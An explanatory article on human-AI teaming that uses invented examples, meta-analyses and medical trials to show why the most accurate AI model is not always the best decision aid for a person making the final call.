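# Why the most accurate AI model may not be the best decision aid for a human-AI team

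## How can a team do worse with a more accurate model?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine-learning model makes a prediction and a person makes the final decision. Some doctors, loan officers and bail judges work this way, as does anyone who asks a chatbot a question and then decides whether to believe the answer. The model usually outputs a label, such as "clot" or "no clot", often with a confidence, a number for how probable the label is. The person can follow the advice, reject it, or weigh it against other information. Researchers call the pair a human-AI team. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from two related arrangements, in which a formula combines the person's prediction with the model's, or a rule sends each case to only one of them.

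A hospital choosing between two models will normally pick the one that scores higher on a test set. This is usually sensible, but the test measures the model by itself, and in practice the radiologist makes the final diagnosis.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies 389 radiologists at a large academic health system who used AI software while reading 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. The software flags each scan as positive or negative when it enters the reading queue. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top and shows an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious region. If it detects none, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. The radiologist then reads the scan and decides whether there is a clot. Radiologists agreed with 84% of the positive flags and 97%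 of the negative ones, and the share of positive flags they rejected fell from 30% in the first year to 12% in the second.

As Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out, disagreement may have fallen because radiologists learned that the alerts were reliable, or because they gradually stopped checking. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations, so they can't show whether the diagnoses improved. To tell the two apart, one needs to know how often the software was right, and what the radiologists did when it was right and when it was wrong.

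### The basic terms

*Standalone performance* is how well a model does when its output is the final decision. *Team performance* is how good the final decisions are when a person makes them with the model's advice. A set of scans with confirmed diagnoses is enough to measure a radiology model's standalone performance, but measuring team performance also requires radiologists.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two ways a team can succeed. *Augmentation* means that the team does better than the person alone. *Synergy*, which many papers call complementarity, means that the team also does better than the model alone. Many teams achieve only augmentation. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), for example, 95 people evaluated tutors' responses to students with advice from GPT-4 models fine-tuned for the task. People with the advice did better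 than people without it, but worse than the AI alone.

*Overreliance* is following the model when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting or discounting it when it is right. One person can do both, so it doesn't help much to ask whether radiologists trust AI "too much" or "too little" overall. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adds that someone who accepts every suggestion from a very accurate system will score well without relying on it appropriately. They are only complying, and have no way of catching the system's errors.

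*Log loss*, a common training objective, penalises a model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the true answer. The penalty grows as p shrinks, from about 0.11 when p is 90% to 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 10%. A model is *calibrated* if the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 15% of all scans show a clot, a model that gives every scan a 15% chance of a clot is calibrated but useless to a radiologist.

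### The arithmetic of a team

Every team's accuracy splits into two parts, according to whether the model was right:

Team accuracy = P(model right) × P(final decision right, given model right) + P(model wrong) × P(final decision right, given model wrong)

A team's accuracy is a weighted average of two rates: how often the team is right when the model is right, and how often it is right when the model is wrong. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any model and any person. When there are only two possible answers, the first rate is 100% minus the share of good advice the person rejects, and the second is 100% minus the share of bad advice the person follows. (With more than two answers, someone can reject bad advice and still get the case wrong.) The model's standalone accuracy determines only the weights, so a benchmark score gives a buyer one of the three numbers needed to calculate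 the team's accuracy.

The following example is invented. A hospital can buy model A or model B for the same radiologists.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 90% | 86% |
| Final decision right when the model is right | 92% | 95% |
| Final decision right when the model is wrong | 20% | 55% |
| Team accuracy | 84.8% | 89.4% |

With model A, the team's accuracy is 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.848. With model B, it is 0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.55 = 0.894. Over 1,000 scans, model A makes 100 errors. The radiologists catch 20 of them and wrongly overrule the model on 72 other scans, so the team makes 152 wrong diagnoses. Model B makes 140 errors. The radiologists catch 77 of them and wrongly overrule the model on 43 other scans, so the team makes 106 wrong diagnoses, 46 fewer than with model A.

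If the radiologists had the same two rates with A as with B, 95% and 55%, the team would score 91.0%, 1.6 points better than with B. In general, a more accurate model always produces a more accurate team as long as the two rates stay the same and the first is higher than the second. Each added point of model accuracy raises team accuracy by the difference between the rates, which is 0.4 of a point in this case. So a team can do worse with the more accurate model only if at least one of the rates drops far enough to outweigh that gain. In the example, the drop lowers the team's score by 6.2 points.

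The rates may drop because people behave differently with A, for instance by checking less. But the catch rate can also fall when behaviour stays the same, because the mix of errors changes. Suppose A avoids the easy mistakes that any radiologist would notice. Its remaining mistakes are harder, so radiologists catch a smaller share of them. This does no damage if B also makes all of A's errors, since the radiologists would have caught most of the mistakes that A avoids. But if A makes new errors where radiologists are also weak, the team can do worse even when the radiologists are as careful as before.

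The identity weights all errors equally, but a missed clot can kill, while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary course of blood thinners. A full comparison of A and B would weight the two kinds of error separately.

### Do real teams look like this?

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collects studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The paper's counts are enough to calculate every term in the identity. In a study where 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI with a simulated AI, the AI was right 80% of the time. The final decision was right in 80% of the cases where the AI was right and 66% of those where it was wrong, so the team scored 77%. In a study where 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video with a real AI tool, the tool was right only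 73% of the time. The corresponding rates were 95% and 42%, so the team scored 80%.

The weaker AI had the better team, and only that team showed synergy, since the endoscopists alone scored 77%. The tasks and clinicians were different, so this is not a direct comparison of the two models. The counts do show that the conditional rates vary enough in practice to outweigh a seven-point gap in standalone accuracy. On the knee team, the radiologists caught 203 of the AI's errors but turned 249 of its correct answers into wrong ones, which made the team less accurate than the AI alone. Most of that loss was underreliance by radiologists who had started with the wrong answer and stuck to it.

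Experiments have produced figures like the invented 20% for model A. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with category suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of them wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced radiologists 25%, and very experienced radiologists 46%.

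That experiment had no round without AI, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have done unaided. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) included such a round. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 mammograms, then read the same ones again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Surprisingly, on the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, the readers did better with the tool, clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. The study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than a clinic would see. It is therefore informative about what happens when the tool is wrong, but not about a team's overall accuracy in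 a clinic.

Improving one of the two rates can also worsen the other. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of presenting an AI assistant to people who were checking factual claims, on examples where the model was unsure. The presentations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, and overall they were no better than no assistance. Showing only the evidence and the search results, without the AI's verdict, helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

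### Does a person have to decide?

If the radiologists at the invented hospital are right 82% of the time on their own, both teams show augmentation. The team with B also shows synergy, because its 89.4% accuracy is higher than both the radiologists' 82% and B's own 86%. But model A alone is right 90% of the time, which is more often than either team. The hospital should therefore buy B if a radiologist must make the decision, but if not, and accuracy is all that matters, it should buy A and use it without a radiologist.

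Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a reasonable yardstick where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Outside those cases, *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should be involved when they could improve their results by always following the AI. The legal limits on automation are also changing. Blake (2026) reported in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that a September 2026 certification lets software from the company Vara issue reports on normal breast screening exams in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist. It would be a mistake to assume that decisions in medicine, or in any other field, will always be made by a person.

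### What the claim is

The most accurate model is not necessarily the best aid for a person who makes the final decision. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) made roughly this argument in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* Models can rank differently by standalone accuracy than by the accuracy of the teams they assist. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) reports a case in which a system built from models that were individually less accurate than the standard model raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with using the standard model.

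Accuracy still matters, and the broad evidence suggests that stronger models are generally better aids. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review of 420 papers on generative AI, found that people gained more from AI when the AI alone was stronger than they were than when it was weaker. This is a correlation across very different experiments, but it is what we would expect from the identity if the conditional rates don't usually fall sharply as models improve. Within a single experiment, *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) had people answer questions using assistants that look up documents, built on language models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. People did significantly better with either of the larger models than with the smallest, but there was no significant difference between the two larger models.

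A reversal therefore needs a cause, something that lowers the conditional rates or puts the model's errors where people can't catch them. Researchers have proposed several:

- **Training objective:** log loss rewards a model for improving on every case, including those where the person would ignore its advice anyway.
- **Shared information:** a person who treats the model's advice as independent evidence counts the shared part twice, and Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, prove that a more capable model can then make the team less accurate.
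- **Underuse:** people override correct advice, as the experienced tutors in *AI Knows Best?* often did, and the model's extra accuracy never reaches the decision.
- **Reduced effort:** the rarer the errors, the less it pays to look for them, an argument that Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations at the Wharton School, makes in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*.
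- **Unpredictable errors:** a person can learn to catch mistakes that follow a pattern, and has little chance against fewer mistakes that follow none.

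## How often do people with AI do worse than the AI alone?

The radiologists at the invented hospital did worse with either model than model A would have done alone. Real teams also do worse than the AI alone, on average, when the AI alone outperforms the person alone. The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported results for people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems.

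The experiments measured performance in different ways, including accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted the results to a common unit, *Hedges' g*. It is the difference between two averages, divided by how widely individual scores spread:

g = J × (average of first group − average of second group) / pooled standard deviation

J corrects for small samples. It is roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N people in total, or 0.99 for 100 people, so it rarely changes g much. If people average 70% on a task without AI, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.64 means that people with AI average about 76.4%. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

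The 106 experiments yielded 370 effect sizes because many tested several conditions. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is called augmentation. But they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not show synergy.

The effect size of −0.23 compares teams with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, so it doesn't quite measure how teams compare with the AI alone. In experiments where the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI on average (g = −0.54). Where the person was better, the average team beat both (g = +0.46).

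We can't tell from the −0.54 how many teams fell short, because it is an average effect. The results also varied greatly, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team. About 98% of the variation in the synergy results came from something other than sampling error, and the factors the researchers examined explained only some of that variation.

### Fake reviews and birds

One study in the meta-analysis found both patterns using the same design. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have gained another four points by always following its advice.

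In the same study, people also classified images of birds. The interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy were the same as before, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, well above the AI's 73%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis is plausible, but there is at least one other possible explanation. Someone who is good at recognising birds may know more things that the AI doesn't, and so have more to contribute.

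The kind of task also mattered. When people chose among fixed options, teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19). This estimate came from only 34 effect sizes, and the true effect could easily be zero, but it was significantly higher than the estimate for decisions. Whether the AI gave explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference.

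I expect publication bias to favour successful teams. The researchers found signs of it in the comparison with people alone, so the 0.64 may be too high, but they found none in the synergy results.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a separate meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, which similarly found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

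### The update for generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative. *AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 review of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, shares almost no studies with it. In the newer review, AI agents search for papers, screen them, extract the numbers and rerun the analysis as new studies appear.

The October run drew 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The negative figure is based on much less data because most experiments didn't measure the AI alone. It uses 171 effect sizes from 54 of the 451 experiments, and those 54 may not be typical.

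The confidence intervals for the two estimates overlap, the tasks and participants differ, and the newer estimate shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is therefore not good evidence that teams are getting worse.

Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. People also gained more when the AI explained its answers, a pattern the 2024 meta-analysis did not find. These comparisons are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. They also tested each factor separately, so the apparent benefit of explanations could come from something else about the experiments that used them.

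The automation also adds uncertainty. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. An auditing agent from a different model family agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. Still, a conventional meta-analysis and an automated one found the same pattern in sets of studies that barely overlap, which is somewhat reassuring.

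### Falling short of a better AI is not being harmed by it

Neither meta-analysis shows that better models make people's decisions worse. In an invented example, a person is right 70% of the time alone, 76% with a model that is right 80% of the time, and 82% with a model that is right 90% of the time. The team falls four points short of the weaker model and eight points short of the stronger one. The stronger model looks worse when judged by synergy, even though the person's accuracy is six points higher with it than with the weaker model.

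To show a reversal, an experiment has to give comparable people a weaker and a stronger model for the same task. The meta-analyses mostly compare across experiments, and their results suggest the opposite of a reversal. In the 2024 data, as in *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more when the AI was better at the task than they were (g = 0.74).

This doesn't prove that upgrading a model helps, either. An AI can outperform people because the model is good or because the people are weak at the task, and weak performers have more room to improve.

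### Doctors with GPT-4

Medical trials show in more detail how human-AI teams lose a model's advantage. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US doctors to work with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases, which were adapted from real patients and had never been publicly released.

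Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave points for the final diagnosis, plausible alternatives, the evidence for and against each alternative, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

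GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The researchers had developed its prompt over several rounds, while the doctors got no training in prompting. The transcripts show that every doctor whose records survived used the chatbot, so the poor result wasn't due to doctors ignoring the tool. The trial didn't test whether the cause was bad prompts, rejection of good suggestions, or something else.

The same group's trial of treatment decisions, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, went better. It randomised 92 doctors and gave them up to five cases, in which new information arrived in stages. The questions covered decisions that depend partly on the patient's wishes and the likelihood of follow-up, such as what to do about a lung nodule found by chance. Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points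 (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

These scores look low because the rubrics listed far more points than any one answer was likely to cover. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* that a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail. The rubrics also didn't deduct points for wrong answers, which favours long responses. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 to 3.7 points, which was still statistically significant.

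The finding that doctors with GPT-4 matched the model is imprecise. The model's score came from 25 responses, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 9.0 points in the model's favour to 7.2 points in the doctors'. The model's lead over doctors without it was also smaller, at about 7 points and not statistically significant, so doctors using it had less room to fall short of it.

### Members of the public with chatbots

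Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found a much larger gap. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the symptoms were their own. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a chatbot running a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

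When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

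In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, partly because users left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and users supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those.

Even when a relevant condition came up in the conversation, users often left it out of their answers. They had some reason to be selective, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than the unfiltered suggestions.

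The models' standalone scores were also a poor guide to their performance in conversation. Command R+ scored lowest of the three alone, at 90.8%, but mentioned a relevant condition in 73.2% of conversations. Llama 3 scored 99.2% alone but mentioned one in only 67.0%. Each conversation figure is uncertain by about six points either way, so this isn't solid evidence of a reversal, and Command R+ users did not give better final answers. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict the results either. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the relevant questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients played by GPT-4o found relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

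Newer models have since replaced all of those tested in these three trials. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's newer models are significantly better at health questions than the one in the trial. A GP who co-authored the trial answered this kind of objection in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, arguing that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Better models could ask for missing symptoms and make fewer bad suggestions, which would help with both losses, but we can't tell how much from the 2024 data.

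### Why some teams keep more of the advantage

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) separates the two losses, using a newer model, GPT-5. Its 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases. Those in the AI group gave their own answers, saw GPT-5's suggestions, and could then revise. The suggestions were fixed in advance, so a participant's bad prompt couldn't make them worse.

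Participants listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. In 178 cases, a participant started out wrong and saw a correct suggestion, but only 85 of those answers became correct. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. Most of the remaining gap was therefore due to underreliance.

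*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 doctors with the same cases and scoring method as the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, but changed how they worked with the model. A facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case, and a customised GPT-4 compared its assessment with theirs and commented on where the two differed. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for doctors' initial answers without AI. The AI alone scored 87% according to the results section, though the abstract gives 90%.

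One way to compare these studies is to ask how much of the AI's advantage people captured:

Share captured = (person with AI − person without AI) / (AI alone − person without AI)

| Task | Person without AI | Person with AI | AI alone | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% | 78% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4, doctors' own prompts | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4, structured workflow, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
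| Treatment decisions, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Kidney diagnosis, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The shares are rough estimates, especially for treatment decisions, where the AI's advantage was small and uncertain. In the public trial, the share for naming medical conditions was negative because chatbot users did worse than the control group.

The contrast between the two GPT-4 diagnosis trials suggests that giving the model the whole case matters a lot. The doctors' unaided scores were almost identical, so differences in skill probably don't explain it. But the prompt, the instructions and the way the model presented its advice also differed, and the second trial took place a year later, when doctors had more experience with chatbots. Any of these could have contributed.

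Another possible factor is whether people have to give up their own answer to use the advice. A doctor writing a treatment plan can add the model's good ideas to their own, while a doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis has to abandon it. This would fit the better results for creative tasks in the 2024 meta-analysis, and would also fit the treatment trial, where part of the benefit disappeared after adjusting for length. However, no one randomised whether people had to give up their answer, and *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists the task, the available information, the scoring and the interaction as possible reasons why the two trials by Goh and colleagues had different results.

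In all of these medical trials, the "AI alone" scores also depended on people who had already gathered the relevant facts and written them up. A patient at home can't give a chatbot a doctor's summary of their symptoms, so the 94.9% score in the public trial was never available to the participants. Goh and colleagues make a similar point about their 92%, and warn against using it to argue for diagnosis without doctors.

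Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan facilities, in which only some clinicians had help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no sign that the AI caused harm, and any benefit was probably modest.

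## What does a model's training objective leave out?

Much of the loss in the medical trials came from how people used the models. But even when a person uses advice perfectly, the team can have the wrong model, because developers usually train and choose models with measures that leave out the person.

Accuracy and log loss both score every case as if the model made the decision alone. Suppose a radiologist reads a scan from scratch whenever the software is less than 75% confident. On those scans, the patient's outcome is the same whether the software gave the true answer a probability of 60% or 70%. The log loss still falls from 0.51 to 0.36, so training favors that change even if it makes the advice slightly worse on scans where the radiologist would have followed it. Accuracy has the same flaw, because correcting a wrong label raises it by the same amount whether or not anyone would have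 used that label.

### When to accept the advice

Bansal and colleagues built a simple model of this situation. The person sees the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the case alone. A correct decision is worth 1 and a mistake costs β. Solving a case takes effort worth k (the paper writes λ), and a person who solves a case is right with probability a. The payoffs are:

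| | Final decision correct | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − k | −β − k |

Let c be the model's confidence in its answer, and suppose the answer really is right with probability c. The expected utility of each choice is then:

Accept: c − (1 − c)β = (1 + β)c − β

Solve: a − (1 − a)β − k = (1 + β)a − β − k

Setting the first to be at least as large as the second, and dividing by 1 + β, gives the threshold for accepting:

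c ≥ a − k/(1 + β)

If solving a problem themselves takes no effort, people should accept only advice that is at least as likely to be right as they are. Effort lowers this threshold, but by less when the penalty for a mistake is larger. For a person who never errs (a = 1), with effort k = 0.5 and mistake penalty β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. It rises to about 0.92 if β is 5. If β is 1 but the person is right only 80% of the time (a = 0.8), the threshold falls to 0.55.

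Someone who follows this rule gets the better option on each case, so the team's utility is the average over all cases of:

max{(1 + β)c − β, (1 + β)a − β − k}

With a = 1, k = 0.5 and β = 1, accepting is worth 2c − 1, while solving is worth 0.5 regardless of the model. The team therefore gets 0.5 whether the model is 51% or 74% confident, since both are below the 75% threshold.

### The more accurate model loses

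In an invented example with those numbers, both models are calibrated, so their average log loss on cases with confidence c is −c ln(c) − (1 − c) ln(1 − c).

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 74% on every case | 80% on half the cases, 60% on the rest |
| Accuracy | 74% | 70% |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.573 | 0.587 |
| Share of cases accepted | 0% | 50% |
| Team utility | 0.50 | 0.55 |

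Model 1 falls just short of the threshold on every case, so the person solves them all and gets 0.50. Model 2 clears the threshold on half the cases, where accepting is worth 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The person solves the other half and gets 0.50 on those, so the average is 0.55. A developer comparing the two on accuracy or log loss would pick Model 1.

The team does better with Model 2 here only because the person has less work to do. The person never errs, so every final decision is right with Model 1, while 10% are wrong with Model 2. Those mistakes lower the team's average reward by 0.20, because each one loses a reward of 1 and adds a penalty of 1. Not having to solve half the cases raises it by 0.25.

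The reversal can occur even when solving takes no effort. In that case, if the person is right 75% of the time, the threshold is still 0.75, but the team is right in 75% of cases with Model 1 and 77.5% with Model 2.

If the person never makes mistakes and β = 1, Model 2 is the better aid only for thresholds between 0.68 and 0.80, which correspond to effort costs between 0.40 and 0.64. Below 0.68, the person accepts Model 1's advice on every case, so its higher accuracy makes it the better aid. Above 0.80, the person ignores both models.

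### Where the conflict comes from

This trade-off would not exist for a model that gave the true probability of each answer given everything in its input. Such a model would have the lowest possible log loss, and a person using the threshold rule could do no better with any other model built on the same input. Real models can't fit everything, so improving a model on some cases often makes it worse on others.

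Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that can only separate two classes with a straight line. The line with the lowest log loss passes so close to one group of cases that the person has to check them, even though the model classifies them correctly. Tilting the line moves it far enough from that group that the person can safely accept the model's answers there. The tilt also puts another group on the wrong side, which lowers the model's accuracy, but the team performs better overall.

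This suggests that the mismatch should matter most for models that fit the data poorly. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) support this in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, though they study decisions such as how much stock to order, where no person interprets the advice. They compare two methods. One fits a model by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising log loss, and then uses it to optimise the decision. The other directly chooses the model that minimises the cost of the resulting decisions. This direct method does better when no model in the chosen family is close to the truth, but maximum likelihood can do better when the family is nearly right.

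When a model fits the problem poorly, the version with the best standalone performance can be much worse for the team than the best delegate. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) considers a person who hands some cases to a machine and doesn't review its answers. In the paper's worked example, there are four equally common kinds of case, which the person can tell apart but the machine can't. The person handles one kind perfectly and the other three badly. The machine with the best standalone performance compromises between all four kinds, with an average squared error of 202. A machine fitted only to the three kinds that the person finds hard has a higher standalone error, about 268, because it does terribly on the fourth. But the person never hands over the fourth kind, so the team's error is only 5.3 with this machine, compared with 54.5 with the first.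 The paper proves that the best standalone machine can be arbitrarily worse for the team than the best delegate.

### What happened on real data

Bansal and colleagues tested their idea on two synthetic datasets and four real ones covering German credit applications, FICO credit risk, criminal reoffending and deaths in hospital (MIMIC). On each, they trained a linear model and a small neural network to minimise log loss, then retrained them to maximise a formula for team utility. For the main results, they assumed a = 1, k = 0.5 and β = 1, and averaged over 50 random splits.

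They measured utility in two ways. *Expected utility* depends on the probability that the model gave to the true answer. *Realised utility* uses the actual payoffs, which are 1 for accepting a correct answer, −1 for accepting a wrong one and 0.5 for solving the case. For the linear models, retraining had these effects:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy | Change in expected utility | Change in realised utility |
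|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 (synthetic) | 0.858 | −0.165 | +0.102 | +0.061 |
| Moons (synthetic) | 0.885 | −0.020 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| German credit | 0.754 | −0.015 | 0 | −0.019 |
| FICO | 0.729 | −0.247 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| Reoffending | 0.669 | −0.170 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| MIMIC | 0.881 | −0.004 | +0.066 | −0.035 |

The researchers designed Scenario1 to resemble their straight-line illustration, and it worked as intended. The retrained model was less accurate on uncertain cases but made more confident predictions that the person could accept. On MIMIC, expected utility rose by 0.066 with almost no loss of accuracy.

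The neural network trained on log loss for Scenario1 is a more extreme case, with an accuracy of 1.000 but a realised utility of only 0.854. Since it made essentially no errors, the shortfall implies that the person was solving about 29% of the cases unnecessarily. The retrained network was only 90% accurate, but realised utility rose to 0.911. However, the original network was badly underconfident, so raising its stated confidence might have improved utility more than retraining did, without any loss of accuracy.

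Retraining raised expected utility, the quantity it was optimising, in ten of the twelve combinations of dataset and model. But realised utility, the team's actual payoff, fell in nine of the twelve, including all eight on real data.

### Why the two measures disagree

The formula for expected utility is probably part of the problem. When the person accepts the model's answer, the formula sets the team's utility at 2p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave to the true answer. In half of the cases, Model 2 is 80% confident and is right 80% of the time. In those cases, p is 0.8 when the model is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, which averages 0.68. The formula therefore gives 0.36, while the person's actual payoff from accepting averages 0.6.

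If Model 2 reported 100% confidence on those cases, while still being right 80% of the time, the formula would give 0.6. If it reported a confidence just below 75%, the person would solve the cases and the formula would give 0.5. Reporting 80%, which matches its accuracy, gives the lowest score of the three. Over all cases, Model 2 scores only 0.43, so ranking the models by this formula would wrongly put Model 1 first.

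Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if nobody can raise their expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) gives a standard example of a rule that isn't proper, which scores a forecast by the probability it assigned to the true answer. The formula that Bansal and colleagues used for training can reward overconfidence, although they argue that expected utility encourages calibrated confidence.

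On FICO, the formula underestimated the original linear model's utility. It gave 0.487, slightly below the 0.5 that the person would get alone, but the realised utility was 0.575. Because of this underestimate, retraining replaced a useful aid with a model that was unsure about every case and had an accuracy of 48%, so the person went back to solving every case.

The paper's most worrying example has the same weakness. On the reoffending data, a model that was 67% accurate gave an expected utility of 0.485, lower than people would get unaided, but a realised utility of 0.520, slightly higher than unaided. The claim that this model harmed the team therefore holds only for expected utility.

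Bansal and colleagues noticed the mismatch and checked whether poor optimisation explained it. They cut each dataset down to two features so they could search exhaustively for the best linear model. Expected utility rose on all six datasets, but realised utility still fell on five. When they searched for realised utility directly, they beat log loss on four of the six datasets, though the gains on the two real datasets among those four were only 0.005 and 0.007. On the other two, German credit and FICO, the search overfitted and did slightly worse than log loss. These results give some evidence from real data that the model with the lowest log loss is not the best for the team, but the available improvement was tiny.

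They also varied the person's accuracy and the penalty for mistakes. Gains in expected utility were generally larger when the person was less accurate. On FICO, the gain was 0.013 for a person who never errs and 0.133 for one who is right 80% of the time. A larger penalty usually reduced the gain. As β rose from 1 to 5, the gain fell from 0.066 to zero on MIMIC, but rose from zero to 0.118 on German credit. These figures all rely on the flawed formula, so they are weak evidence of how much a real team would gain.

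### The imaginary person

The experiments had no human subjects and instead represented the person with a formula that assumes rational behaviour. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* lists rationality among the strong assumptions of this early work, which later training methods replace with richer models of behaviour.

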